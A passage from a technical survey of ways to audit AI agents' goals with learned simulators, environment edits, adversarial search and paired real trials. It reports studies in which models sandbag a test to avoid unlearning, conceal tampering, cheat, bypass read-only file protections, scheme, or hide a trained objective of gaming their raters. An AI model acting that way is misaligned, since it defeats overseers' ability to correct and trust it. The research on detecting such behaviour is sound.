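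Off-distribution images may confuse the agent and make a misgeneralized goal look more likely than it is. An agent that can't interpret a scene may do whatever usually worked in training, and a goal that the agent learned by accident usually predicts the same behaviour. In CoinRun, for example, a confused agent and a wall-seeking agent would both run to the right.

As a control, the auditor can run the agent in the simulator with the coin in its usual place and compare its behaviour with recordings of real play. If the agent hesitates or falls into pits that it normally clears, the general appearance of the simulation is probably disturbing it. If it plays normally, that explanation is less likely, but the moved coin could still confuse it. The auditor can also compare the agent's activations in the simulated episode with those in real ones, since an image that looks fine to a person may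 still produce unusual activations.

### When a search finds the simulator's mistakes

An optimizer searches for whatever raises its score, and an error in the simulator may do that more easily than a realistic event. Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2018. They trained a simulator on 10,000 episodes of random play in a scene from the video game *Doom*, where the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then trained an agent entirely inside the simulator.

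In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some episodes, stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the agent could sometimes make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent also received the simulator's hidden state as input, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random by raising its *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely predictions more common. They trained a separate agent at each temperature and tested it in both games:

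| Temperature | Average score in the simulated game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game. The agent trained in the least random simulator did no better, although its simulated score was almost perfect. The monsters in that simulator never fired, whatever the agent did. The simulator lacked the feature that the task was about, so the agent had nothing to exploit. In more random simulators the monsters did fire, but the extra randomness made it harder for the agent to rely on the simulator's flaws. Too much randomness made the game so hard that the agent learned less.

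An audited agent usually has fixed weights and has not trained in the auditor's simulator, so it has had no chance to learn such tricks. The auditor's search is a greater risk. Suppose one simulated episode in 1,000 contains an error that makes the agent seem to pursue the wrong goal, and one in 100,000 reveals a wrong goal that the agent really has. A million episodes would contain about 1,000 false cases and 10 real ones. A search that selects episodes by how revealing they look would return both kinds, and about 99% of its findings would be false.

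Zhou and Zhang measured something similar for planners, which search a simulator for the best sequence of actions. They counted the failures in which the planner had chosen a sequence with a high predicted value but a low real one. In a long kitchen task, these made up 31.5% of failures with a simulator trained mainly to reconstruct what it had seen, and 9.7% with one also trained to separate actions with different outcomes.

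An auditor can check a finding by repeating the test with new random seeds and at several temperatures, because a result that depends on one precise flaw will often disappear. This won't help if every version has the flaw, for example if the simulated monsters never fire.

### Why predicting recorded episodes well is not enough

A simulator can predict recorded episodes accurately while learning little about the effects of actions. In recordings of a skilled agent, the scene largely determines the action. For example, the agent jumps when there is a pit ahead. A simulator could learn that pits are followed by frames of the agent in the air and ignore the jump command. Its error on the recordings would be low, but it would show the agent clearing the pit even if the agent had chosen to stand still.

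This matters in a goal audit because the auditor hopes to see the agent do something new. If the agent turned back for a moved coin, a simulator trained only on agents running right might keep scrolling to the right. An auditor who judged the goal by the agent's position on the screen would then get the wrong answer. Recording the agent's button presses would let the auditor notice that they conflict with the simulated movement.

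More recordings of the same behaviour can't fix this. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that plan with a learned simulator. They construct a family of two-step environments that differ only in what untried actions would have led to. The agent's recorded episodes look the same in all of them. In some, the simulator caused the agent's poor result, while in others the agent's decision rule did. No analysis of the episodes can distinguish the two extreme cases better than chance, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate about everything the agent did.

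Gaggar, Berry and Murphey propose a direct test in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, from November 2026. They start two episodes from the same state, with the same actions except for a small change to the first one. The true effect Δ is the difference between the resulting states in the real environment, and Δ̂ is the difference that the simulator predicts. Their *action-perturbation metric* is

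AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction of no effect scores 1. Suppose a nudge to a robot arm moves a block 2 cm further left. A simulator that predicts 0.5 cm to the left scores 0.75. One that predicts 2 cm to the right scores 2, which is worse than predicting no effect. Because the metric compares differences, a constant error in how the simulator represents the scene cancels out. The average over many tests gives more weight to changes with larger true effects.

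They used it to compare training data for a simulator of a robot arm. One version was trained on 100,000 steps of successful demonstrations, and the other on the same number of steps with random noise added to the actions. The two predicted the robot's state about equally well. Five steps after the change, however, the version trained on noisy data was about 16% better on AP when the robot was pushing a cube, and about 48% better when it was inserting a peg (0.75, compared with 1.39 for the version trained on clean demonstrations, where lower is better).

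The improvement was not consistent. In the cube task, the noisy data gave worse results both one step after the change (1.31 versus 0.76) and ten steps after it (1.31 versus 0.97). Computing AP requires resetting the real environment to exactly the same state, so for now it works only when a coded simulation stands in for the real environment. AP also tests small changes to the agent's normal behavior, and turning back for a coin is a large change.

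*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) shows that a simulator can represent the present well but badly mispredict the effects of actions. In three trained copies of a simulator for a running robot, the robot's current speed could be read from the internal state, but the copies' predictions of how a change in action would affect speed five steps later had *R*² scores between −3.4 and −6.3. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score is worse than predicting no effect. The predicted change in the overall internal state was roughly right even though the part representing speed was wrong, so a general measure of similarity would have missed the error. Five copies of a different simulator did better, scoring close to zero, so the failure is not universal. But an auditor can't rule it out by checking how well a simulator represents the current scene.

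*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in language models. The researchers edited saved games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, for example by adding money to a civilization's treasury. They then continued the edited and unedited games and asked eleven language models to forecast both. On the main score, where predicting no effect gives 0, nine of the models scored below −0.3. Most of them predicted the direction of the effect better than chance but not its size. They also changed their forecasts as much after placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect, as after real ones. The models were forecasting outcomes many turns ahead rather than simulating each step for an agent, so the scores may not carry over directly to tool simulators.

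Alongside the version with the moved coin, an auditor could make a placebo version with a moved cloud, which should not matter under any goal on the list. If the agent's behaviour changes as much for the cloud as for the coin, the change is not evidence about whether the agent's goal involves coins.

### Warning signals and their blind spots

Several research groups are developing ways to detect a *hallucination*, a simulated event that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, while the simulator is running. Hansen and Wang use three signals that need no labelled examples:

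- *Round-trip error*: they decode a predicted latent into an image, encode the image again and measure how much the latent has changed.
- *Instability*: they measure how much the prediction is still moving in the later denoising steps.
- *Disagreement between seeds*: they generate the same step several times with different random noise and compare the results.

Fast scenes raise all three signals, so each is divided by the amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out clips from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with the error of the simulated episode was about 0.80 in absolute value. Round-trip error on the ten new tasks was much lower after further training on them. These results come from a fairly small simulator, with 350 million parameters, and only from simulated tasks. The signals may also miss a mistake that the simulator makes consistently. If it cleanly redraws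 a level with the coin back by the wall, every seed may give the same result and the round-trip error may stay low.

Alrasheed and colleagues instead train a separate network on real transitions to judge whether a predicted state could have followed from the current one. In two navigation environments, its AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was 0.80 and 0.69. They also checked whether the agent's action explained the predicted change, but this did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.49). The simulator had received the action as input, so even its wrong predictions tended to be consistent with it. Their method relies on errors looking implausible, so it misses predicted futures that could have happened but would not have.

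*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) trains a detector for hallucinated clips by comparing simulated robot videos with real ones. On 50 short clips that people had labelled, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones. An auditor who discarded blurry episodes and kept sharp ones could therefore increase the share of hallucinated episodes. The detector may miss other types of error, because it learned from hand-designed measures of geometry, motion and appearance, and the tasks were short.

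Another common signal of simulator error is disagreement between several simulators trained on the same data. Vakalis finds that this signal ranks errors correctly near the training data but is less reliable further away, where counterfactual episodes often fall. An attempt to correct the signal for distance from the training data made its ranking worse in new situations.

When a search finds mostly artifacts, most of the findings can still be artifacts even after a fairly good detector has filtered them. Suppose the detector removes 75% of artifacts and wrongly removes 25% of genuine cases, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.80 allows. Of the 1,000 artifacts and 10 genuine cases in the earlier example, about 250 artifacts and seven or eight genuine cases would remain.

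### Which errors matter, and when to trust a result

A simulator can make many errors in an episode without affecting the result. Li, Lee and colleagues look for the few errors that do affect it. They create hybrid episodes that follow the simulator at some steps and reality at others, and measure how the agent's total reward changes. They score each step by its *Shapley value*, the average change in total reward when that step switches from reality to the simulator, across combinations of real and simulated steps in the rest of the episode.

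An episode with *T* steps has 2ᵀ combinations, far too many to test, so the method splits the episode into halves, discards any part that makes no difference and keeps splitting the rest. With fewer than 160 rollouts, it found the blackouts responsible in Pong episodes of up to 3,000 steps. In a version of CoinRun where wind spoiled some of the agent's jumps, it traced the loss in a 1,000-step episode to two of the ten spoiled jumps.

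A goal audit could replace the researchers' measure of reward with a measure of the behaviour in question, such as whether the agent turned back for the coin. The auditor would then learn whether the finding depended on a step that the simulator got wrong. However, the method needs a real environment that can be restarted from any point, and an auditor who had one might not need a learned simulator. The experiments also compared two versions of a coded game, with errors that the researchers had planted. The method assumes that only a few steps matter and that their effects don't cancel out.

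Zhu and colleagues propose a rule that a planning agent should act on its simulator's predictions only if the predicted advantage is larger than the simulator's possible error plus the uncertainty in the estimate. On one test of calling software tools, a small Llama model succeeded on 69% of tasks by itself, 22.5% when it always followed the simulator, and 78% when it used the rule.

The same reasoning can apply to an audit. Suppose an agent turns left in 70% of simulated episodes with a coin behind it and in 10% of episodes without one. If *e* is 1% and each episode lasts 50 steps, each figure could be wrong by up to 39.5 points, so simulator error alone could account for the 60-point difference. If the auditor judges the agent's direction after 20 steps, each figure could be wrong by at most 18.2 points. The difference would then be too large for simulator error alone to explain, provided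 the auditor has run enough episodes to estimate both figures precisely.

This argument depends on how accurate the estimate of *e* is. One of Zhu and colleagues' methods sets the error limit from past comparisons whose real outcomes are known, and its guarantee covers new comparisons of the same kind. Past comparisons with the coin by the wall would not justify the same limit for a coin in the middle of the level. To set a limit for that case, the auditor would need some real episodes with the coin moved.

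## Comparison with editing the real environment and with adversarial search

An auditor who can run real episodes with the coin moved may not need a learned simulator. *Environment editing* means changing the real environment, a coded simulation or a prompt, and then rerunning the agent. In *adversarial search*, an optimizer looks for situations in which the agent behaves worst or its behavior reveals the most about its goal. Neither method depends on a learned model of the world, but both can mislead an auditor about an agent's goal.

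### Moving objects in a maze

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, indicated which end held the pill. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and pill location. In mazes like A's training mazes, both agents found the pill at least 98.7% of the time. When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, B still found it 99.6% of the time, but A found it only about half the time. Changing the floor almost completely determined which end A chose and made no difference to B's choice.

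Because the maze was a program, the researchers could rewind an episode, change one thing and replay it with the same random numbers. This gives a strict counterfactual without an assumption such as Gumbel-max. However, moving the pill showed only that A was not following it. Someone still had to suspect that the floor influenced A, and Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying the feature an agent uses can be much harder than discovering the problem.

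Edits can also suggest that an agent has several goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. The researchers let it appear anywhere else and kept 5,239 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it usually went to the corner but sometimes reached neither.

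The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on the maze's layout. A statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using only the distance from the cheese to the corner and two measures of the distance from the decision square to the cheese. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even when the walking distance was the same. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. An auditor who had tried only one or two mazes could have confidently concluded that the agent's goal was the cheese, or that it was the corner.

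Evidence from inside the network makes it less likely that the agent had trouble seeing distant cheese. In a middle layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Changing a single activation could often send the agent towards a chosen spot, but moving the cheese itself worked better. An edit to the environment affects every part of the network that responds to the cheese, including any parts the researchers have not found.

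### Editing prompts and files

An edit to a language-model agent's environment can be as small as one changed sentence. In a 2026 study of what they call model forensics, Aditya and Gerson investigated why models did suspicious things in four test environments. They used only methods that don't require access to a model's internals, such as reading its written reasoning, questioning it and editing its environment. Editing was by far the most effective way to test an explanation.

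| Behaviour | Edit | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 warns investors that a company's product is used to track an ethnic minority | Remove the ethically troubling content | 65% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 conceals that someone has tampered with a test | Attribute the tampering to an employee instead of an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately does badly on a maths test | Make clear that the user does not want this | 60.5% | 4.2% |
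| Kimi K2 Thinking cheats at finding a secret number | Present the test as a casual game | 76.8% | 56.5% |

The R1 tampering result is surprising because the tampering was meant to keep AI out of autonomous weapons in both versions. If R1 had been acting only for that reason, it should have mattered much less who did the tampering. In its reasoning, R1 often appealed to consistency with its earlier copy.

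Other edits were harder to interpret. Kimi K2.5 issued a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model was partly trying to protect people with money at stake. But changing the recipient also changes whether disclosing a company's secrets is appropriate, so the low rate for reporters might reflect caution instead.

The study describes three ways in which an edit can mislead:

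- *The agent may not interpret the edit as intended.* Adding a sentence to say that the maths test was meant to measure R1's maximum ability still left it underperforming in 34.9% of runs. R1 often noticed the sentence but gave more weight to a document about the consequences of a high score.
- *The edit may introduce a new influence.* Presenting the secret-number test as a casual game made Kimi K2 Thinking more likely to treat it as a hacking puzzle. This probably encouraged cheating, so the fall from 76.8% to 56.5% may understate the effect of removing the test framing.
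- *A strong motive can hide a weaker one.* Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced Kimi K2.5's warnings only from 65% to 59%. Once the researchers had removed several other reasons to warn investors, the same change reduced them from 19% to 3%.

A learned simulator would not remove any of these problems, because the auditor still has to choose what to change and work out how the agent understood the change. Aditya and Gerson caught the first two problems by reading the models' reasoning. Most robot policies and game agents produce no such text, so their auditors depend more on placebo edits and on testing the same explanation in several ways.

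### Continuing a real transcript

Invented scenes often look like tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from real coding sessions instead. A language model picks a suitable point to cut a session. As in Petri, an auditor model then plays the user and the tools, here for up to three exchanges, and steers towards a chosen situation. A judge scores only what the tested agent does after the cut.

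The 900 audits covered every combination of 100 public sessions, three situations and three agents. To measure realism, a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions and picked the more realistic one. On a subset of 90 audits, it picked the audit 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions those audits started from 43% of the time, so the continuations were almost as realistic as the originals. The agent never said outright that it was in a test, but it showed possible suspicion of this in five of the 900 audits.

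In one situation, agents had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only, and they tried to bypass the protection in 87–94% of audits. They may have been disregarding a restriction, or they may have thought the file's permissions were set wrongly. To find out, Lim and Neo reran the same 100 sessions with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro made no further attempts, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. In another, it tried to unlock the file by reflex, reread the rule and put the change elsewhere. Editing the environment in this way therefore ruled out a simple misunderstanding as the explanation for some of Kimi K3's attempts, but did not show a consistent goal behind them.

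Low rates are harder to interpret. The agents used a colleague's login details in only 1–6% of audits, but in some audits they never came across the details. Also, every session began with a Claude model's work, but none of the tested agents was a Claude model. An agent may behave differently when it continues work that it didn't do.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) combines editing with fully simulated tools. Across 400 scenarios, it separately varies whether the agent has an assigned long-term goal, how much pressure it is under, what hints it receives and who monitors it. Assigning a long-term goal increased scheming (covertly pursuing a misaligned goal) the most. In several models, monitoring only the agent's actions also increased it. The absolute rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the study kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed. If the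 prompt supplies the goal, the experiment mainly tests how far an agent will go to pursue it, rather than which goal the agent already had.

### Searching for rare failures

Editing depends on the auditor thinking of the right change. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) automated the choice for two agents in coded simulations, one driving a car and the other keeping a humanoid upright. Both agents failed so rarely that random testing was very slow. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so testers would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than its training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

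The researchers trained a network to predict the probability of failure, *f*(*x*), from the starting conditions *x*. The final agent failed too rarely to train the network, so they used episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The search draws many ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. In the median case, this took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the driver and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Counting the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for the driver and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

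A search of this kind doesn't show how common a failure is, because it concentrates on the worst cases. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with a second procedure, which keeps each ordinary starting condition with probability √*f*(*x*) and gives failures from over-sampled conditions less weight. If *C*ᵢ is 1 when test *i* fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over *n* tests is

*p̂* = (*Z*/*n*) Σᵢ *C*ᵢ / √*f*(*x*ᵢ),

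where *Z* is the average of √*f* over ordinary conditions. For example, suppose 1% of tracks are hard, with a predicted failure rate of 4%, and the rest have a predicted rate of 0.01%. Hard tracks then make up about 17% of the tests, and a crash on an easy track counts 20 times as much as one on a hard track. For the driver, this gave a reliable estimate from 750 episodes instead of 11,000. A goal audit could use the same weighting to estimate how often an agent would pursue the wrong goal in ordinary use.

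The method has two weaknesses for that purpose. It assumes that earlier versions of the agent failed in similar ways, but those versions may have had a different goal. It also searches only ordinary starting conditions, so in CoinRun it would never move the coin.

### Searching by regret

A level in which the agent scores badly may just be impossible. *Regret* allows for this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy on the same level. If *V*(π, θ) is the expected score of policy π on level θ, its regret is

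*G*(π, θ) = maxπ′ *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ).

The regret is zero if the cheese is walled off, because every policy scores zero. It is high if the agent goes to the corner when it could have reached the cheese.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a search for high regret to choose training levels. The paper explains why a wrong goal can survive ordinary training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the wrong goal from the right one. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, which training may not correct. The search finds those levels, and the agent trains on them more often.

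In a maze game where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that went for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. With regret-based selection of levels, 1% was enough. One version of the search also changed levels at random. If these changes could move the cheese out of the corner, the method could work even when every original level had it there.

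The search depends on knowing the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, the researchers estimated that score from the highest one the agent had achieved on the level. An agent that collected too many keys rarely achieved a high score by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. As a result, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best score exactly, that method worked for every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

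These experiments trained new agents. An auditor could run the same search on a finished agent, but would need to know the intended reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace that single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards, which suits an auditor who doesn't know the agent's goal. They also prove that if expected regret is zero even in the worst available environment, optimising the average of the remaining candidate rewards gives optimal behaviour in every available environment. The auditor could stop at that point, because any remaining uncertainty about the reward makes no difference in those environments.

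### Telling incompetence from a different goal

High regret shows that the agent did badly by the intended standard, either because it pursued a different goal or because it failed for another reason, such as getting lost. The usual next step is to score the same episodes by the suspected goal. An agent that scores 0.1 for reaching the cheese and 0.9 for reaching the corner is probably pursuing the corner. One that scores 0.1 for both is probably incompetent or pursuing something else. In the regret study, the agents from ordinary training scored highly on the proxy goal in levels that distinguished it from reaching the cheese.

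The suspected goal should also predict the agent's behaviour in new levels. As a second check, the auditor can test the skill when no goals conflict. In the maze, the auditor could make the path to the corner pass through the square where the cheese had been. If the agent can walk there on its way to the corner, its earlier failure to reach the cheese was not because it couldn't follow the route.

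R1's maths test shows why even a competent agent's failure can be misleading. According to a document in the test, a score above 50% would lead to R1 being "unlearned" rather than deployed, so its poor scores looked like self-preservation. When Aditya and Gerson reversed the rule so that low scores led to unlearning, R1 underperformed in only 5 of 432 runs, so it could clearly do the arithmetic. But its reasoning in the original test showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. The successful edits clarified what the user wanted without removing the threat. Underperformance then almost disappeared, even though an agent trying to protect itself would still have had a reason to do badly.

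### How the methods compare

None of these studies tests all three methods on the same agent, so the table is a judgement based on separate experiments.

| | Environment editing | Adversarial search in a coded simulation | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A scene or prompt that the auditor can change, and the agent | A simulation that a program can reset many times, a score to optimize, and the agent | Recordings of the environment, and the agent |
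| Cost per episode | Low for code and prompts, high for physical scenes | Low, but the search may need many episodes | Often lower than a physical trial, after a large initial cost |
| Range of situations | Those the auditor can think of and stage | Those the level generator can produce | Very wide, but less reliable far from the recordings |
| Realism | Highest for physical scenes, though props and prompts can look artificial | Limited by the code | Can look convincing while getting the effects of actions wrong |
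| Typical false finding | A side effect of the edit looks like a motive | Incompetence looks like a different goal | A simulator artifact looks like a preference |
| What it shows about goals | Which features change the agent's choice | Where the agent departs from the intended goal | What the agent may choose in scenes that are hard to stage |

Running times are particularly hard to compare. A simulated driving episode took about 10 seconds in 2018, judging by the times that Uesato and colleagues report, but these studies include no equivalent figures for learned simulators or physical robots.

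The closest experiment to a direct comparison is a control by Lim and Neo. They ran the same three situations on the same agents, but had the auditor model invent the whole scene instead of continuing a real session. The judge picked the fully invented audits over real sessions 29% of the time, compared with 42% for the continuations. A language model wrote the later tool results in both cases, so the difference shows the value of starting from a real session rather than of using real tools.

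### Which to use first: a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot packs products from two open bins. When an order names a new product, the robot sometimes packs a familiar one from the other bin. It may prefer familiar objects, fail to recognize new ones, or habitually reach for the left bin, where the familiar products have usually been. The example and its numbers are invented.

The auditor should start by editing the real scene, because swapping two products is easy and safe. Twenty trials of each of these arrangements would be a reasonable first test:

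| Products in the bins | Product ordered | Suppose the robot packs |
|---|---|---|
| Two new products | One of them | The right one in 18 trials |
| Familiar on the left, new on the right | New | The familiar one in 13 trials |
| New on the left, familiar on the right | New | The familiar one in 12 trials |
| One familiar, one new | Familiar | The right one in 20 trials |

The first row shows that the robot can usually tell new products apart. The second and third rows make it unlikely that the robot reaches left out of habit. Together, the results suggest that familiar products attract the robot strongly enough to override many orders. To test whether this attraction reflects a goal, the auditor could put the familiar product behind an obstacle.

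At three minutes per trial, the 80 trials take four hours. A learned simulator would save no time at this stage and would add its own errors. If the company already has a coded simulation of the warehouse, a sensible next step is to use adversarial search to find the layouts in which the preference spoils the most orders. The auditor would need to score wrong choices separately from dropped products, or the search might mostly find layouts that cause poor grips.

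A learned simulator starts to pay for itself when the number of scenes is large. If building and checking it takes *F* hours, and a real and a simulated episode take *c*_real and *c*_sim hours of staff time, it saves time once the number of episodes exceeds

*F* / (*c*_real − *c*_sim).

If *F* is 300 hours, a real trial takes three minutes and reviewing a simulated one takes 20 seconds, the break-even point is 6,750 episodes. Testing 200 products in 50 layouts would take 10,000 episodes, so the simulator would be worth building if its predictions were accurate enough. It could also be worth building for far fewer scenes if they were dangerous, such as ones with a worker's hand between the robot and a familiar product.

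The auditor can also combine the methods. An edited photograph can serve as the first frame of a simulated rollout, as in the Veo study, so the auditor could add a hand or a new product to a picture of the real bins and simulate what the robot does next. A search could then choose among many such edits. The 80 real trials would still be useful because they include the new products missing from the warehouse's older recordings.

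## Checking a simulated finding against reality

Suppose the warehouse auditor runs 1,000 simulated orders for new products and sees the robot reach for a familiar product in 300 of them. It would be too early to report that the robot's goal is to pack familiar products, because other explanations may fit the same episodes and the real robot may behave differently.

### Before reporting a goal

The auditor should first write down the rival explanations, including the dull ones. The list should cover preference, poor recognition, habit, and the possibility that the simulator draws new products too badly for any robot to recognize them. Writing the list helps because auditors get attached to their first idea. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents that investigated other models tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

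The auditor then uses each explanation to predict episodes that have not yet been run. The old episodes are a poor test because the auditor devised the explanations to fit them, and a search may have picked them because they looked revealing. The best new episodes are ones where the explanations predict different results, such as an order where the familiar product is on the right.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) scored auditors by this kind of prediction. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote down a rule, which a second AI model applied to 90 new cases. When the trained models gave no reasons for their decisions, the auditor's rules correctly predicted 75.0% of new decisions on average,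 but only 57.2% when the hidden rule used four facts, which is not much better than guessing. A rule that fits ten cases can still fail on new ones. These auditors saw randomly chosen cases, whereas an auditor with a simulator can choose cases where the remaining explanations predict different decisions.

Repeating the audit in a second simulator helps only if the second has different faults. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) compares two robot simulators pretrained on the same recordings, and both tended to underestimate how well policies performed. The auditor should therefore train the second simulator on different recordings where possible. If the agent is a language model, the repeat audit should use a different model to invent the scenes. In Slater and colleagues' audits, the effect of giving the auditor model extra material depended on which auditor and target they paired.

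The last step is to recreate a small sample of the simulated scenes in reality, as Google DeepMind did with the laptop and scissors. OpenAI checks its forecasts against real use for the same purpose, but does so after release. The sample should include arrangements for which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. If the real robot only packs the wrong product again, that confirms the behaviour but leaves its cause unknown.

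One real replication is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. A failed replication is weaker evidence if the behaviour is rare, because 50 random trials have about a 60% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of trials. To check one striking episode, the auditor should restage its exact opening scene several times.

### Correcting the simulated rate

A few real trials can also correct a rate estimated from many simulated ones. Statisticians call the method *prediction-powered inference*, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted it to robots. The auditor runs *N* episodes only in the simulator, and another *n* both in the simulator and in reality. Both halves of a pair start from the same scene and instruction, with the same policy. The corrected rate is

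(1/*N*) Σⱼ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

Here *f* is 1 if the simulated robot reaches for the wrong product and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is defined the same way for the real robot. The first term is the simulated rate. The second is the average of real minus simulated outcomes, which removes the simulator's bias.

In the warehouse, the simulated rate is 30%. Suppose the auditor stages 50 matched pairs, and the robot reaches for the wrong product 16 times in the simulator and 10 times in reality. The simulated rate is too high by 6 in 50, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 18%.

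How precise this is depends on how often the pairs disagree. The standard error is √(*s*²_diff/*n* + *s*²_sim/*N*), where *s*²_diff is the variance of the differences within pairs and *s*²_sim is the variance of the simulated outcomes. Two patterns of disagreement would both give 18%:

| Basis of the estimate | Estimate | Variance per trial or pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 20% | 0.160 | 5.7 points |
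| Pairs disagree 6 times, with only the simulated robot wrong | 18% | 0.106 | 4.8 points |
| Pairs disagree 10 times: only the simulated robot wrong in 8, only the real one in 2 | 18% | 0.186 | 6.3 points |

When simulated episodes are plentiful, the simulator improves the estimate only if the differences between real and simulated outcomes vary less than the real outcomes do. With ten disagreements, the auditor would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator, even though the simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of 0.51.

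Without any real trials, the auditor would have reported 30% with a standard error of 1.4 points, which looks precise but is probably wrong. With six disagreements, even an unlimited number of simulated episodes would reduce the standard error only from 4.8 to 4.6 points, while another 50 pairs with the same pattern of disagreement would reduce it to 3.6.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and a physics simulator. One policy, trained to put a tomato on a plate, had to do the same with other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated evaluations to 60 matched pairs of real and simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale where complete success is 1. The method required over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have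 needed for the same precision.

For a more general policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, π0 succeeded more consistently, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. These experiments measured task progress rather than goals, and a learned simulator might match reality more or less closely than the physics simulator did.

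A related method, *control variates*, gives the simulator less weight when it predicts real results poorly. With ten disagreements, a weight of 0.44 would reduce the standard error to about 4.9 points. But the auditor has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tested this method, adding simulations could make its intervals less likely to contain the true average.

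### What the correction assumes

The auditor has to choose the pairs at random from the situations the rate describes. If the auditor staged only episodes in which the simulated robot had gone wrong, every difference would be 0 or −1, and the corrected rate would usually be too low. The auditor also cannot correct for scenes that are too dangerous to stage. *X4Val* (2026) shows how to combine real and simulated results when they cannot start from the same scenes, though the method still needs some real outcomes.

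The correction also applies only to the average. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a robot simulator whose predicted success rates were on average 0.42 points too high across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Predictions for individual combinations were off by an average of 7.08 points, but errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. An auditor who wants to know how the robot treats glass jars therefore needs real trials with glass jars.

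The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that simulated evaluations also inherit the mistakes of whatever judges the videos. The paired trials correct for these mistakes on average, provided someone scores the real outcomes accurately.

Finer scoring can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores but only 18 with a continuous score. The warehouse auditor could measure how far the arm moves towards each product, instead of recording only which one it picks up.

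### Auditing agents with planted goals

A corrected rate measures how often the robot goes for the wrong product, but the auditor could still be wrong about why. Nobody can look up an ordinary agent's true goals, so researchers plant goals in some agents and test auditors on those.

The best-known test is the 2025 auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of four teams worked out that Anthropic's model was secretly trying to get high ratings from the models that scored it. The developers had trained this objective into the model, partly with invented documents, and then trained the model to conceal it. The successful teams could search the training data and examine the model's internals.

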